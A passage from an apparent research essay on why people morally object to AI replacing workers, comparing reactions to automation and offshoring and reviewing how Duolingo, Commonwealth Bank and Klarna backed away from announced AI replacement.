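The researchers disagree less about the numbers than about how to judge the people surveyed. The summary that Marginal Revolution reproduces treats insensitivity to benefits as a sign that reasoning has stopped. It describes an opponent who gives one practical objection, sees it refuted by the evidence, and moves on to another, and it concludes that anyone listening is "watching someone feel." Inzlicht similarly complains, in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), that people sometimes refuse to question their strong opinions. Oldemburgo de Mello is more cautious. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she grants that an uncompromising moral position on AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what researchers know about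 AI and about how people come to moralise things.

The evidence gives Inzlicht's side some support. The preprint reports that people who moralise AI usually defend their view in practical terms, which is odd if their real reasons are moral. The single underlying trait also supports his side, because a worry about care or accountability should apply more strongly to some uses than to others. When Eriksson and colleagues recalculated the five moral qualities to remove any influence of a person's overall verdict, the qualities predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation in acceptability instead of 91.4. Part of what people report as the risk or dishonesty of a use may therefore follow from having already decided against it. However, the recalculation was deliberately severe, and the qualities still predicted nearly half of the variation.

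Moving from one objection to the next is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because a person can have several reasons and still hold the others after one is answered. People may also give practical reasons because an employer or a regulator will listen to those and not to arguments about dignity.

A stronger defence is that there was no benefit for the respondent to ignore. Suppose a survey asks a churchgoer to imagine an AI that outperforms her priest at lower cost. If she thinks confession means telling one's sins to a fellow human being, then no machine can outperform the priest, however well it talks, and her refusal is a judgment about what the job is. The sprinter is the plainest case, since cars are already faster than athletes but replacing the athletes with cars would not improve the Olympics. On this view, answers recorded as insensitivity to benefits are really disagreements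 about whether the benefits exist. The defence works only where a person's presence is part of the service. It does not cover a respondent who would keep file clerks human however good and cheap the AI, and it is open to argument for therapy, because a patient may want to recover more than she wants to be heard by a human being.

Accountability is a different reason to object, and it fits judges better. A litigant who loses her case can appeal against a person's reasoning, and the public can sometimes remove a judge whose rulings it dislikes. A better average record does not replace these checks. Two-thirds of the participants who rated an AI judge in small claims cases said it would reduce accountability, compared with 55 per cent for customer service and 34 per cent for office assistance. Engineering and law could at least address this objection. Letting a human overrule the AI judge, and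 making that person answer for the result, would meet much of the objection. Chan and Kurtis's comparison of AI with and without human oversight should show how many objectors agree.

People may also prefer human work out of loyalty to the workers. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, compares the preference for human-made goods with buying union-made products or fair-trade coffee, where the buyer cares who receives the money and does not claim that the coffee tastes better. Evidence that AI does the work well does not address this motive, and the loyalty is as reasonable as any other boycott. A person with this motive should be moved by different evidence, for instance that the displaced workers found better jobs, but none of the surveys offered any.

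Distrust of the company is a cruder reason to refuse to bargain. A company that wants to replace its counsellors commissions the study of how callers fare, chooses the measure of success and publishes the result if it is favourable. A respondent who says that no evidence would change her mind may be refusing to negotiate with a party that controls the evidence. The survey's researchers stipulated the benefit, so this distrust should not have affected her answer, but people do not always answer the question as asked.

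Refusing AI can harm someone else, which weighs against all of these reasons. A woman who will not confide her grief to software bears the consequences herself, and her choice needs no defence. If she also wants to forbid the service to someone who calls at three in the morning, when no counsellor is on duty, she is choosing for a stranger, so evidence about how callers fare should matter to her whatever she believes about human comfort. The seven statements on Friis and Riley's scale lean towards forbidding AI to others, since "off-limits to machines" is a rule for everybody. Oldemburgo de Mello and her co-authors measured only people's own later use.

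## Job losses from automation compared with job losses from offshoring

Surveys that ask only about AI cannot show whether people object to it more than to other causes of job loss. Someone who objects to software replacing a school psychologist might object just as strongly to a cheaper psychologist replacing them. If people treat replacement by AI as a taboo trade-off, they should object more to the software. Testing this requires comparing layoffs in which the same people lose their jobs for different reasons, and researchers have mostly compared automation with offshoring.

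Layoffs anger people whatever the reason. *Don't Downsize This! Social Reactions to Mass Dismissals on Twitter* (Bassanini, Caroli and colleagues, 2025) matched large restructurings announced in the United Kingdom between 2013 and 2018 with tweets that named the companies. Job cuts drew many strongly negative tweets, a reaction four times as large as the positive reaction to announcements of new jobs.

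Iliewa, Kempf and Spalt (2025), in *Corporate Actions as Moral Issues*, asked 2,047 Americans whether a large company should take each of ten legal actions that would all bring shareholders the same certain profit. Averaged over small, medium and large profits, 88 per cent said the company should not lay off employees, the same share that opposed raising the chief executive's pay. Fewer objected to ending diversity programmes (74 per cent) or using more fossil fuel (66 per cent). Answers hardly changed when the researchers told respondents to imagine themselves as shareholders, customers or employees, so people were probably judging what was right rather than what would benefit them. A company that replaces staff with AI therefore starts with most of the public against it, and whether the use of AI increases that opposition is an open question.

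### Layoffs by cause

*Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, 2025) found that consumers reacted more negatively to mass layoffs due to offshoring than to mass layoffs for other reasons, such as automation. The study included nine experiments with 5,568 participants, and it also analysed 29,045 public responses to layoffs in a large online community and 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where co-author Stefano Puntoni works, offshoring provoked a stronger backlash than automation, outsourcing or internal restructuring.

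The experiments, online responses and EU announcements together cover more than 35,000 cases, but about four in five are online responses. Companies that move work abroad also differ from companies that automate, for example in industry and size, so comparing real layoffs can't fully separate the effect of the reason for the layoffs from the effect of the type of company. The experiments can, because the researchers control what differs between the stories. The online responses and EU announcements are useful mainly as a sign that the pattern exists outside the laboratory.

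The researchers explain the result with the idea of a social contract. Consumers expect a firm to support the members of its own society, and in Puntoni's words "companies and citizens hold an implicit social contract with one another." Every mass layoff violates that expectation, but consumers see offshoring as an especially flagrant violation. This makes sense because a company that offshores still needs the work done and still pays people to do it, but has chosen people outside the society that supports it.

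Consistent with this account, the extra anger at offshoring was greater when the workers who lost their jobs lived in the consumer's own country, when the firm was domestic, and when most of its customers were domestic. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, an American firm that lays off workers in Illinois and opens a plant in Vietnam can expect more damage to its reputation than a Swiss multinational that does the same. A contract binds only its parties, so people in Illinois feel that the Swiss firm owed them less.

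The result about domestic firms is also evidence against the cruder explanation that people dislike foreigners getting the work. That dislike would explain why consumers care more about workers at home, but not why they go easier on the Swiss firm. Someone who resents foreigners should be at least as angry when a foreign company sends Illinois jobs to Vietnam.

The anger at offshoring is moral outrage. In two experiments with adult consumers, Grappi, Romani and Bagozzi (2013), in *The Effects of Company Offshoring Strategies on Consumer Responses*, found that a company's offshoring decision affected what consumers thought of the company, and what they told others about it, through righteous anger. Automation seems to provoke less of this outrage. Knowledge at Wharton suggests that people see automating a plant as inevitable, or at least excusable, and offshoring as a deliberate choice of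 profit margins over people.

*When are Layoffs Acceptable?*, which draws on surveys conducted in Canada and the United States before generative AI, found that respondents considered new technology an acceptable reason for layoffs. They judged layoffs that resulted from employees' own suggestions more harshly than layoffs that followed a fall in demand, apparently because they thought companies should not punish employees for their efforts. That norm could lead people to object to replacing workers with AI in a way it never did with robots. If the bereavement line had its ten counsellors spend a year correcting the software's answers, then dismissed them once the software had learned enough, new technology would still be the reason for the layoffs, but the counsellors' own work would have made them replaceable.

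This leniency toward automation may not be universal either. Jennifer Kim found in 2018 that Americans considered job losses from automation fairer than job losses from outsourcing. When Shetty, in *Job Loss due to Automation Technologies*, repeated the study with millennials in India's IT industry, they considered all displacement unfair, whatever the motive. The replication changed both the country and the respondents' exposure to the risk, so they may have judged automation more severely than Americans did because of where they live or because their own work is easy to automate.

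### Machines, foreign workers and younger workers

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, wrote stories in which several local employees always lose their jobs so that an organisation can cut costs, and varied only what replaces them. Between 150 and 200 Americans judged each version. They said whether they approved of the change, whether they would ban it, how morally wrong or right the manager's action was, and whether their opinion of the organisation had changed.

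Four of the stories compared machines with temporary foreign workers. In the story about a trucking company, participants were much more in favour of banning foreign drivers than autonomous trucks. The gap was smaller for robots that cook and mix drinks at a resort's poolside bars and for an AI system that runs a nuclear power plant. There was no gap for a school that cut its costs by 30 per cent by using robot or foreign teachers. Participants strongly opposed both, so the researchers suspect a floor effect, in which two options score so near the bottom of a scale that neither has room to score much lower than the other.

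Six other stories covered clerical work at a law firm, software maintenance, the reading of hospital scans, manufacturing, film animation and fund management. In each, the organisation could replace its workers with an AI or robotic system, its own branch in a poorer country, a foreign contractor, foreigners on temporary visas, or younger people in place of older staff. Participants objected least to the technology, followed by the foreign branch and then the foreign contractor. They objected most to workers on temporary visas and younger workers. The results were much the same across all six stories, including the one about animators. However, participants read about "AI animation software" before the public had used image generators, and they may have pictured a faster drawing tool.

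In these stories, a foreign contractor provoked more opposition than a foreign branch, whereas the later consumer research found that people reacted more mildly to outsourcing than to offshoring. The two results probably concern different things. Both of Hidalgo's options send the work abroad, but Knowledge at Wharton uses "outsourcing" to mean hiring an external firm, which could be in the same country.

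The social contract has more trouble explaining the reaction to younger workers. A company that replaces its older staff with younger local people keeps every job in the community, yet participants objected to this more than to replacing staff with a machine. Hidalgo and his co-authors suggest that people may consider it more exploitative to profit from somebody's lower salary than from technology. They also suggest that people may see competing with a machine as futile, and so see losing a job to one as more like fate, whereas competing with another person always seems possible. If either explanation is right, part of the anger at offshoring comes from the thought that a company got rid of one person in order to pay another less, and not from beliefs about a firm's duties to its society.

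### Lower prices and fewer jobs

In Hidalgo's stories the organisation keeps the savings, but real automation may also make things cheaper. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, *American Journal of Political Science*, 2025) covers that possibility in a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. A conjoint experiment randomly varies several features of a scenario to estimate how much each one affects people's answers. The scenarios involved generative AI, which makes the study a useful check on older work about robots and factories.

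Vandenbroeck's *The Coming AI Backlash* describes the survey, which ran in November 2023 and used 81 scenarios combining changes in prices and employment. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated 25 per cent of factory jobs and created 25 per cent more data science jobs. In another, prices stayed the same while customer service jobs fell by 25 per cent. Each respondent judged four scenarios, and those who read about AI did not read about offshoring, so nobody could compare the two directly and give the answer that seemed expected.

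Respondents favoured AI over offshoring. The preference was clearest among American Democrats, while support for AI varied more among Republicans and Canadians. Across all scenarios, respondents were at least as sensitive to prices as to employment. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that jobs are sacred, because people should refuse to trade a sacred value for cheaper phones. However, the scenarios described percentages across a whole economy, with no manager to blame and no employee to feel sorry for, and people find it easier to treat such a choice as routine. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), by the same team, reports that support for AI falls when people connect it with job losses.

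The respondents also rated government responses from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). Worker retraining had the highest average, about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Restrictions on immigration averaged 3.4 and restrictions on trade 3.2, although neither would stop a company from buying software. Among Republicans, immigration restrictions were the most popular policy, averaging 4.0. Vandenbroeck also describes a study by the political scientist Nicole Wu, in which hearing that robots threatened jobs made Republicans much more hostile to immigrants and turned Democrats against trade, but almost nobody wanted to slow the technology down.

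People can be angry about automation while showing little anger at machines, because they may direct some of that anger at foreigners, who are easier to blame. A study that measures only how much people condemn the company or the technology will miss this anger and overstate how acceptable people find automation's consequences.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

The strongest evidence that people object more to replacement by machines comes from research that does not include foreign workers. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, compared reactions to workers being replaced by other people and by robots. According to Workplace Insight (2019), 67 per cent of people preferred human replacements when judging as independent observers, but only 40 per cent did when their own jobs were at risk.

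Feelings followed the same pattern. Observers reported more anger, frustration and sadness when they imagined robots replacing staff than when they imagined other people doing so. People who imagined losing their own jobs felt worse about losing them to another human than to a robot.

The researchers explain the reversal by two threats. Losing a job to another person threatens a worker's self-worth, because the employer considers someone like her better at her work. A robot invites less comparison, but it is a greater threat to her economic future. If a colleague gets her job, she can look for the same job at another company, whereas a robot that can do the job in one place may soon do it everywhere, leaving her skills worth little. In the survey answers, the threat to self-worth outweighed the economic one when people thought of their own jobs. Boston University's *Do people prefer being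 replaced by a robot* explains that the threat to self-worth is less salient when the job belongs to someone else.

Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concluded in a Technical University of Munich announcement (2019) that people who have lost their jobs to robots need less help with their self-esteem and more help learning new skills. He also thought it conceivable that employee representatives would respond more weakly to automation than to outsourcing. Six years later, the consumer research on layoffs, co-authored by Fuchs, Puntoni and Armin Granulo, found that automation provoked less anger than offshoring among customers, though this does not show how employee representatives would respond.

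The observers' anger is the better evidence of moral outrage, since their own jobs were not at risk. Still, preferring a human replacement is a milder attitude than condemning an employer who chooses a robot. The result is also hard to reconcile with Hidalgo's finding that Americans would rather see older staff replaced by machines than by younger workers, since both concern a human replacement from the same country. The difference may come from how the question was asked. Each of Hidalgo's participants read about either a machine or a person, whereas people who compare the two directly can hardly overlook that a robot leaves nobody with a wage. The phrase "younger workers" may also suggest cheap labour and age discrimination, which would make that replacement look worse than an ordinary new hire.

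Generative AI could change how people feel about losing their own jobs more than how they feel about other people losing theirs. A warehouse worker need not take it personally that a machine can lift more than he can. But a chatbot competes with writers and therapists in the abilities they are proudest of, so they may feel much the same about losing work to it as they would about losing work to a colleague. If so, fewer than 60 per cent of people would choose to be replaced by a machine rather than a person, and workers and observers would have more similar preferences. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it by using a chatbot in place of the robot.

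### Discrimination by algorithms

People can also be more lenient when a machine rather than a person commits the wrong. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues drew on a real case in which Amazon's program for screening job applicants marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain." In the first of eight studies, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that scored résumés from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The later studies included a sample meant to represent the British public and another of employees at Norwegian technology firms.

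Across the studies, people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers' explanation is that people assume an algorithm has no prejudice against women and so see its decisions as less hateful, although the women who miss out on the job are no better off. A company also gets less credit when an algorithm reduces gender inequality than when its employees do. Hidalgo and his co-authors found a similar pattern in stories about hiring, university admissions, pay and policing, where participants judged humans more harshly than machines for biased decisions and gave them more credit for correcting a bias.

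The finding is not settled. In four studies with 1,252 participants, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found that people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. Yochanan Bigman worked on both sets of studies, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the conflicting results. Perhaps some people have learned that algorithms pick up prejudice from their training data, while others still think of software as neutral.

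This leniency does not carry straight over to layoffs. In the hiring studies the algorithm does the harm, but when a company replaces its counsellors, a manager decides to dismiss them and the software only takes over their work. The software's lack of motive therefore does not excuse the manager. Hidalgo et al. find that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command, which makes it harder for executives to avoid blame by pointing to the AI.

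The importance of motive does carry over. People who think automation was inevitable see little choice in it and so little to resent, while offshoring looks like a decision someone made to save money. If that is why people judge automation less harshly, a company could lose this leniency when its own use of automation doesn't seem inevitable. A profitable firm that replaces staff with AI when none of its competitors has done so will find it hard to argue that it had no choice.

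### What "comparable harm" has to mean

Taken together, the research suggests that observers think replacing a worker with a robot is worse than replacing them with a new employee, but better than replacing them with a worker abroad. The number of jobs lost explains only part of this ranking. Suppose the bereavement line dismisses its ten local counsellors. The table shows how many jobs disappear depending on who does the work afterwards, with an extra column for an observer who counts a job abroad as half a job at home.

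| Who does the work afterwards | Local jobs lost | Jobs lost anywhere | Loss if a foreign job counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new local counsellors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten counsellors abroad | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| An AI system | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In 2019, two-thirds of the observers preferred the new local counsellors to the AI system. Concern for employment can explain that preference without a taboo, because the human option employs ten more people. The comparison that best supports the claim that people condemn AI replacement more than comparable harms therefore involves unequal harms.

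Offshoring should then come between the other two. If an observer values a job abroad at a fraction *k* of a local job, offshoring ten jobs is a net loss of 10 × (1 − *k*) local jobs, while replacing them with AI is a loss of 10, so offshoring can't be worse as long as *k* lies between 0 and 1. But consumers do judge it worse. Either they count a foreigner's gain as a bad thing, which makes *k* negative, or they add a penalty for the betrayal equal to more than 10 × *k* local jobs. With *k* at one half, that is more than five jobs. Consumers' leniency towards foreign firms supports the penalty explanation, since resentment of foreign workers ought to apply whichever company hires them. Taboo trade-offs carry the same kind of fixed penalty in the theory, but here people attach it to offshoring rather than to automation.

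The comparisons by cause come closer to equal harm, and for ordinary work they contradict the claim. They are still imperfect, because people fill in whatever a description leaves out. Iliewa, Kempf and Spalt asked people about ten corporate actions with identical profits. Layoffs were opposed by 88 per cent. Opposition was well below that for outsourcing some of the firm's American operations to a lower-wage country, although this usually means laying off the people who run them. It was about level with opposition to ending diversity programmes or using more fossil fuel. Only 21 per cent opposed a general cost-cutting programme at a newly acquired firm, though such programmes often eliminate jobs too. Respondents had to imagine any harm that was not described, and they objected most when the description named it.

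A study that described one company as "adopting AI" and another as "laying off staff and hiring abroad" would find that people prefer AI, whatever they thought about machines, because only the second description mentions layoffs. People also disagree about what AI does. A survey in the United States and Canada found that a large group expects AI to replace workers and push down wages, while a slightly smaller group expects it to improve workers' skills and help the economy grow. The same sentence about a company buying an AI system is therefore bad news to some people and good news to others.

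To compare reactions to automation and offshoring properly, the two stories must state the same number of dismissals, severance pay and chances of finding other work. Customers must get equally good service, and the company must save the same amount and use the savings in the same way. If one company is struggling and the other is merely greedy, the study measures the effect of the company's reason for the cuts. Hidalgo's stories match the job losses and the savings, but they don't specify how well the new system or the new workers perform.

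A human replacement gets paid and an AI system doesn't, and this is the one difference between the two cases that wording can't remove. A researcher can offset it by adding that the company spends its savings on hiring ten local people for other work. If people still object more to the AI, they are objecting to something other than unemployment. If the extra objection disappears, it was a concern about jobs rather than a moral objection to machines, and it is as open to bargaining as any other economic concern.

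The evidence is also getting old for a field that changes so fast. Hidalgo's stories and the 2019 experiments predate ChatGPT, and the survey of AI and offshoring scenarios ran only a year after its release. A later article also called *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that 26 per cent of American voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 per cent negative ones. Those figures don't directly measure views of offshoring, which is hardly popular either. Iliewa and her colleagues repeated their survey with 287 people in February 2025, eight months after the first round and under a new president, and the ranking of the ten actions barely changed. Moral views of companies can evidently stay stable for that long, but replacing staff with AI was not among the ten actions, and opinions about such a new technology may shift faster.

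The claim is most likely to hold for work that people already want to keep human, such as the roughly 12 per cent of occupations that Friis and Riley class as off-limits. Hidalgo's school was the only workplace where machines lost their usual advantage over foreign workers, though the floor effect makes it impossible to tell whether they would have fallen behind. A nursery would be a better test. Many families already hire carers from abroad, and the Americans Eriksson and colleagues surveyed gave robot childcare only 1.89 out of 7. If people preferred that a nursery replace its local staff with temporary foreign carers rather than robots, that would reverse the preference they showed for the trucking company. Because the numbers of jobs lost and kept would be the same in both cases, the kind of work would have to explain the reversal.

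## Companies that announced AI replacement and then retreated: Duolingo, Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Between May and August 2025, three companies that had presented AI as a substitute for human workers publicly backed away from it: Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app; Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company; and the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest lender. Fortune (2025) compared Duolingo's retreat to Klarna's, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, did the same with the bank's. By their own accounts, the companies retreated in different ways. Duolingo changed how it described its plans, the bank found that it still needed the people it was dismissing, and Klarna hired a few people while its software took on more work. The three cases therefore don't fit a single pattern of companies crossing a moral line, meeting outrage and giving in,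 though the press comparisons can make them look as if they do.

### Duolingo's change of wording

On 28 April 2025, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, Luis von Ahn, emailed his staff that the company would become "AI-first", then posted the email on LinkedIn. Duolingo would phase out contractors if AI could do their work, and a team could hire someone new only if it could not automate the work (Braun, *Duolingo’s CEO outlined his plan to become an ‘AI-first’ company*, 2025). Von Ahn likened the decision to the company's early bet on mobile phones. "The worst thing you can do is wait," he wrote (THE Journal, *Duolingo Goes AI-First in Push for Scalable Learning*, 2025). At about the same time, Duolingo announced that generative AI had let it double its number of courses in record time.

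Some staff and contractors complained, and so did users, most visibly on TikTok. In a clarification posted on 22 May, von Ahn wrote, "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do," and said Duolingo was still hiring at the same speed as before (Willison, 2025, *Luis von Ahn on LinkedIn*). In August he told the New York Times that the reaction "was on me" because he had not given enough context (Fortune, 2025). He also said that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee and did not plan to.

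Neither statement withdrew the policy, and nothing von Ahn said that summer gave freelance translators reason to expect more work. The memo had promised to "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘Continuing to Hire’: Duolingo’s CEO Clarifies AI Stance After Backlash*, but the clarifications were about employees. According to Fortune's August article, the number of contractors will rise and fall with the company's needs, and salaried staff will get more done with AI.

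In April, Duolingo said AI would take over work done by contractors, but by May it was describing AI as a tool that helped employees work faster. Friis and Riley's survey found that the public accepts AI that assists workers much more readily than AI that automates their jobs, which may explain why a company would prefer the later description.

The theory of taboo trade-offs predicts that a proposal alone will anger people, and Duolingo's users did get angry about an announcement. But they also had a practical worry, because they would be taking the lessons, and when a company boasts of doubling its courses in record time, users may suspect that it has stopped checking them. The online complaints mixed anger on the contractors' behalf with doubts about the product, and it's hard to separate the two.

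### What the backlash cost Duolingo

Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote at the time that he could not tell whether the protests threatened the business or came from a loud minority. Duolingo's quarterly results partly answer that question.

| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Growth in daily users on a year earlier | Growth in revenue on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 40.5 | 51% | 39% |
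| January–March 2025 | 46.6 | 49% | 38% |
| April–June 2025 | 47.7 | 40% | 41% |
| July–September 2025 | 50.5 | 36% | 41% |
| October–December 2025 | 52.7 | 30% | 35% |

The memo came four weeks into the quarter that began in April, when growth in daily users fell by nine percentage points, the largest drop in the table. Von Ahn took part of the blame, telling investors in August that growth had come in at the low end of the company's forecast because of the reaction to his remarks about AI. Duolingo had also stopped posting provocative jokes on social media while it tried to improve the mood there. Those jokes had been cheap advertising, so the backlash may have slowed growth more by making the company's posts duller and so attracting fewer new users than by driving existing users away.

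Growth was already slowing before the memo. It was 59 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 and then fell by two to five points each quarter. If it had fallen by another three points, to 46 per cent, Duolingo would have had about 49.8 million daily users instead of 47.7 million. That would make the shortfall about two million people, or 4 per cent, and the memo may not explain all of it. The slowdown also looks larger because the first quarter of 2025 was unusually strong, after Duolingo attracted enormous attention in February by pretending to kill off its owl mascot.

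Duolingo's user growth kept slowing for the rest of 2025, long after von Ahn's clarification. If anger were the main cause, growth would probably have recovered somewhat as people forgot about it. The continued slowdown fits better with a large app running out of new users, or with competition from general-purpose chatbots that can teach languages, though lasting damage to the company's reputation is also possible.

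Duolingo's revenue grew slightly faster in the two quarters after the memo than before it. That growth could hide cancellations, because many subscribers pay for a year in advance and the company spreads the payment across the year in its accounts. A subscriber who decided in May 2025 not to renew might have kept contributing to revenue until the following spring. But if users had left in large numbers, the daily user count would have shown it, and it did not. The backlash probably slowed growth modestly, though there is no comparable app without such a memo to measure the effect against.

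### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its telephone enquiries line. The bot identified what each caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries let staff concentrate on those needing empathy and experience. In July it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* put the total at 90, including staff who answered customers' online messages.

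Commonwealth Bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members who worked on the phones said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls.

Even if the bot saved 2,000 calls a week, as the bank claimed, that was a weak reason to make 45 people redundant. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, the bot was saving about 333 hours a week, or about nine full-time jobs of 38 hours. The saving would equal 45 jobs only if the average call lasted about 50 minutes. The bot may also have saved time by shortening the calls it passed on to staff, but the union says the bank would not substantiate even the 2,000 figure.

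The Finance Sector Union's *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* describes two disputes the union opened with the bank. The first was over hundreds of jobs, mostly in technology, that it said the bank had declared redundant in Australia and then advertised overseas. The union called this a breach of the enterprise agreement, a legally binding collective contract between an employer and its staff. The second was over the 45 customer service jobs. The union complained that the bank would not hand over its health and safety assessment or explain how it had chosen the roles, and that it was hiring people for similar work in India. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

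The bank reversed the job cuts in August, a few days before a hearing set for the 25th. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant." It apologised and let the 45 people choose between staying in their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a redundancy payment. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* says management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

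Public anger, labour law and the workload could each have forced the reversal, but the bank's wording suggests that the law and the workload did so together. Under Australia's Fair Work Act, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has consulted staff as its agreement requires, and could not reasonably have found the worker another position. The bank was paying overtime to get its phones answered, so it would have struggled to meet the first condition. The union would have had a much weaker case if calls had really fallen, and without a tribunal the bank could have paid overtime until the rush was over and carried on with the cuts.

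Bad publicity may have hurried the bank's retreat, since the story made national news. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of trying "to dress up job cuts as innovation", and said that members wanted a say in how the bank used new technology and training for the jobs it would create. This is an accusation of AI washing, in which a company credits AI with something the AI did not do. It had little to do with keeping machines out of human work, since people can be furious at a company they think is lying about its software without having any view on whether software should answer phones.

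The Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues* reports that the bank then restored 11 more jobs, in its broker, consumer finance and digital accessibility teams. The technology workers did worse. The union says the bank admitted it still needed some of their roles but intended to fill them overseas. The Commission ordered the bank to answer the union's questions, but the union found the answers useless. The bank restored the jobs it had tied to AI and defended sending others abroad, even though consumers in experiments by Granulo and his colleagues were angrier about offshoring. If public anger were the main reason for the bank's decisions, the opposite would have been more likely.

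### The bank a year later

The Commonwealth Bank kept cutting jobs in 2026, in much larger numbers than before. It removed about 300 roles early in the year, then about 120 more as part of its wider adoption of AI. Automation directly affected only six of those 120 (Henderson, *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, 2026). In July it announced another 176 cuts in technology and engineering, and denied that the work was going overseas (iTnews, *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*). It announced 172 more in September. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) gives the union's total for the year as more than 1,000, after a record annual profit of A$11 billion. The bank replied that more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles.

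Angrisano called the September cuts "savage", but the bank did not reverse them. The same union protested at least as loudly as it had in 2025, over more than twenty times as many jobs during the year, with far less success than it had with the 45 jobs. The comparison is rough because the jobs were different and some of the disputes were about India, not AI, but it makes public criticism an unlikely explanation for the 2025 reversal.

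Commonwealth Bank changed how it prepared staff for the cuts and how it talked about them. Its *Future workforce* (2026) announced a programme costing about A$90 million over three years. Under the programme, the bank breaks each role into tasks, tells employees which of them AI may take over, and points them towards skills in demand. Affected staff can try out a vacant role for four weeks. Spread evenly, the programme costs about A$30 million a year, or less than 0.3 per cent of the bank's annual profit.

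In May, the chief executive argued in *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (Comyn, 2026) that companies should not use AI merely to cut costs. He wrote that losing a job can take away a person's sense of identity as well as their income, but that "some work will be done by smaller teams" anyway, and that it would be unfair to workers to pretend the bank could preserve every role. In the terms of the theory, this presents a taboo trade-off, between 45 people and the cost of a phone line, as a tragic one, between the pain of some workers and the country's prosperity, which the bank professes to find hard. Tetlock's hospital experiment suggests that observers forgive an agonised decision-maker only if they accept that the choice was tragic. The union plainly does not accept this, and mentions the profit every time.

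### Klarna's few new hires

Klarna made bigger claims for AI than either of the others and retreated the least. In early 2024 it said its OpenAI-powered chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, published by Klarna investor Sequoia Capital, puts the saving at about $40 million a year, or $57,000 an agent, and describes the 700 as contractors. Klarna had also stopped hiring for its own payroll. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 its headcount had fallen by 22 per cent to 3,500, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Two months later Sebastian Siemiatkowski, its chief executive and co-founder, said he believed AI could already do every job that people do.

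In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again. He said it had given too much weight to cost, and "what you end up having is lower quality." He also said customers should always be able to reach a person if they wanted one. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna had taken on only two freelance agents, in a trial that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, for pay starting at 400 kronor, about $41. A spokesperson told her that Klarna would still not replace employees who left and was "very much still AI-first."

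The Independent reported that the new remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents who worked for Klarna through outsourcing firms, so even a successful trial would not have reduced the role of the software. Klarna hoped the new workers would know the company better than the outsourced agents did.

Siemiatkowski soon said that the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was handling 1.3 million requests a month, as many as about 800 people used to handle. Klarna added that the assistant dealt with two-thirds of customer service chats, resolved them in two minutes compared with eleven for human agents, and scored as well on customer satisfaction. It could also explain why Klarna had turned a customer down, which it could not do at launch. By November 2025 the company was crediting it with the work of 853 agents.

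These figures are roughly consistent. If 800 people handled 1.3 million requests a month, each dealt with about 77 a working day. At eleven minutes each, that is 14 hours of chat, which is possible only if an agent conducts about two conversations at once, as Klarna's do. But if Klarna still used at least 2,000 outsourced agents, software doing the work of 800 was covering less than 30 per cent of the total work while handling two-thirds of the chats, because people were left with the long and difficult cases, and perhaps with other tasks besides chat. This also weakens the claim about satisfaction, because an assistant that takes the easy questions should score higher than the people who get the hard ones, and it only matched them.

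Klarna said it retreated because of the quality of its service. Siemiatkowski said that cost had counted for too much, which is the complaint people make about a taboo trade-off, but he was talking about customers, not the 700 contractors. Klarna did not apologise to the contractors or offer them their work back. An outside test also supports the practical explanation. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, found in 2024 that the assistant recited documents accurately and quickly handed him over to a person. It worked as a filter, so Klarna still needed people to help the customers it passed on.

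### How often companies rehire

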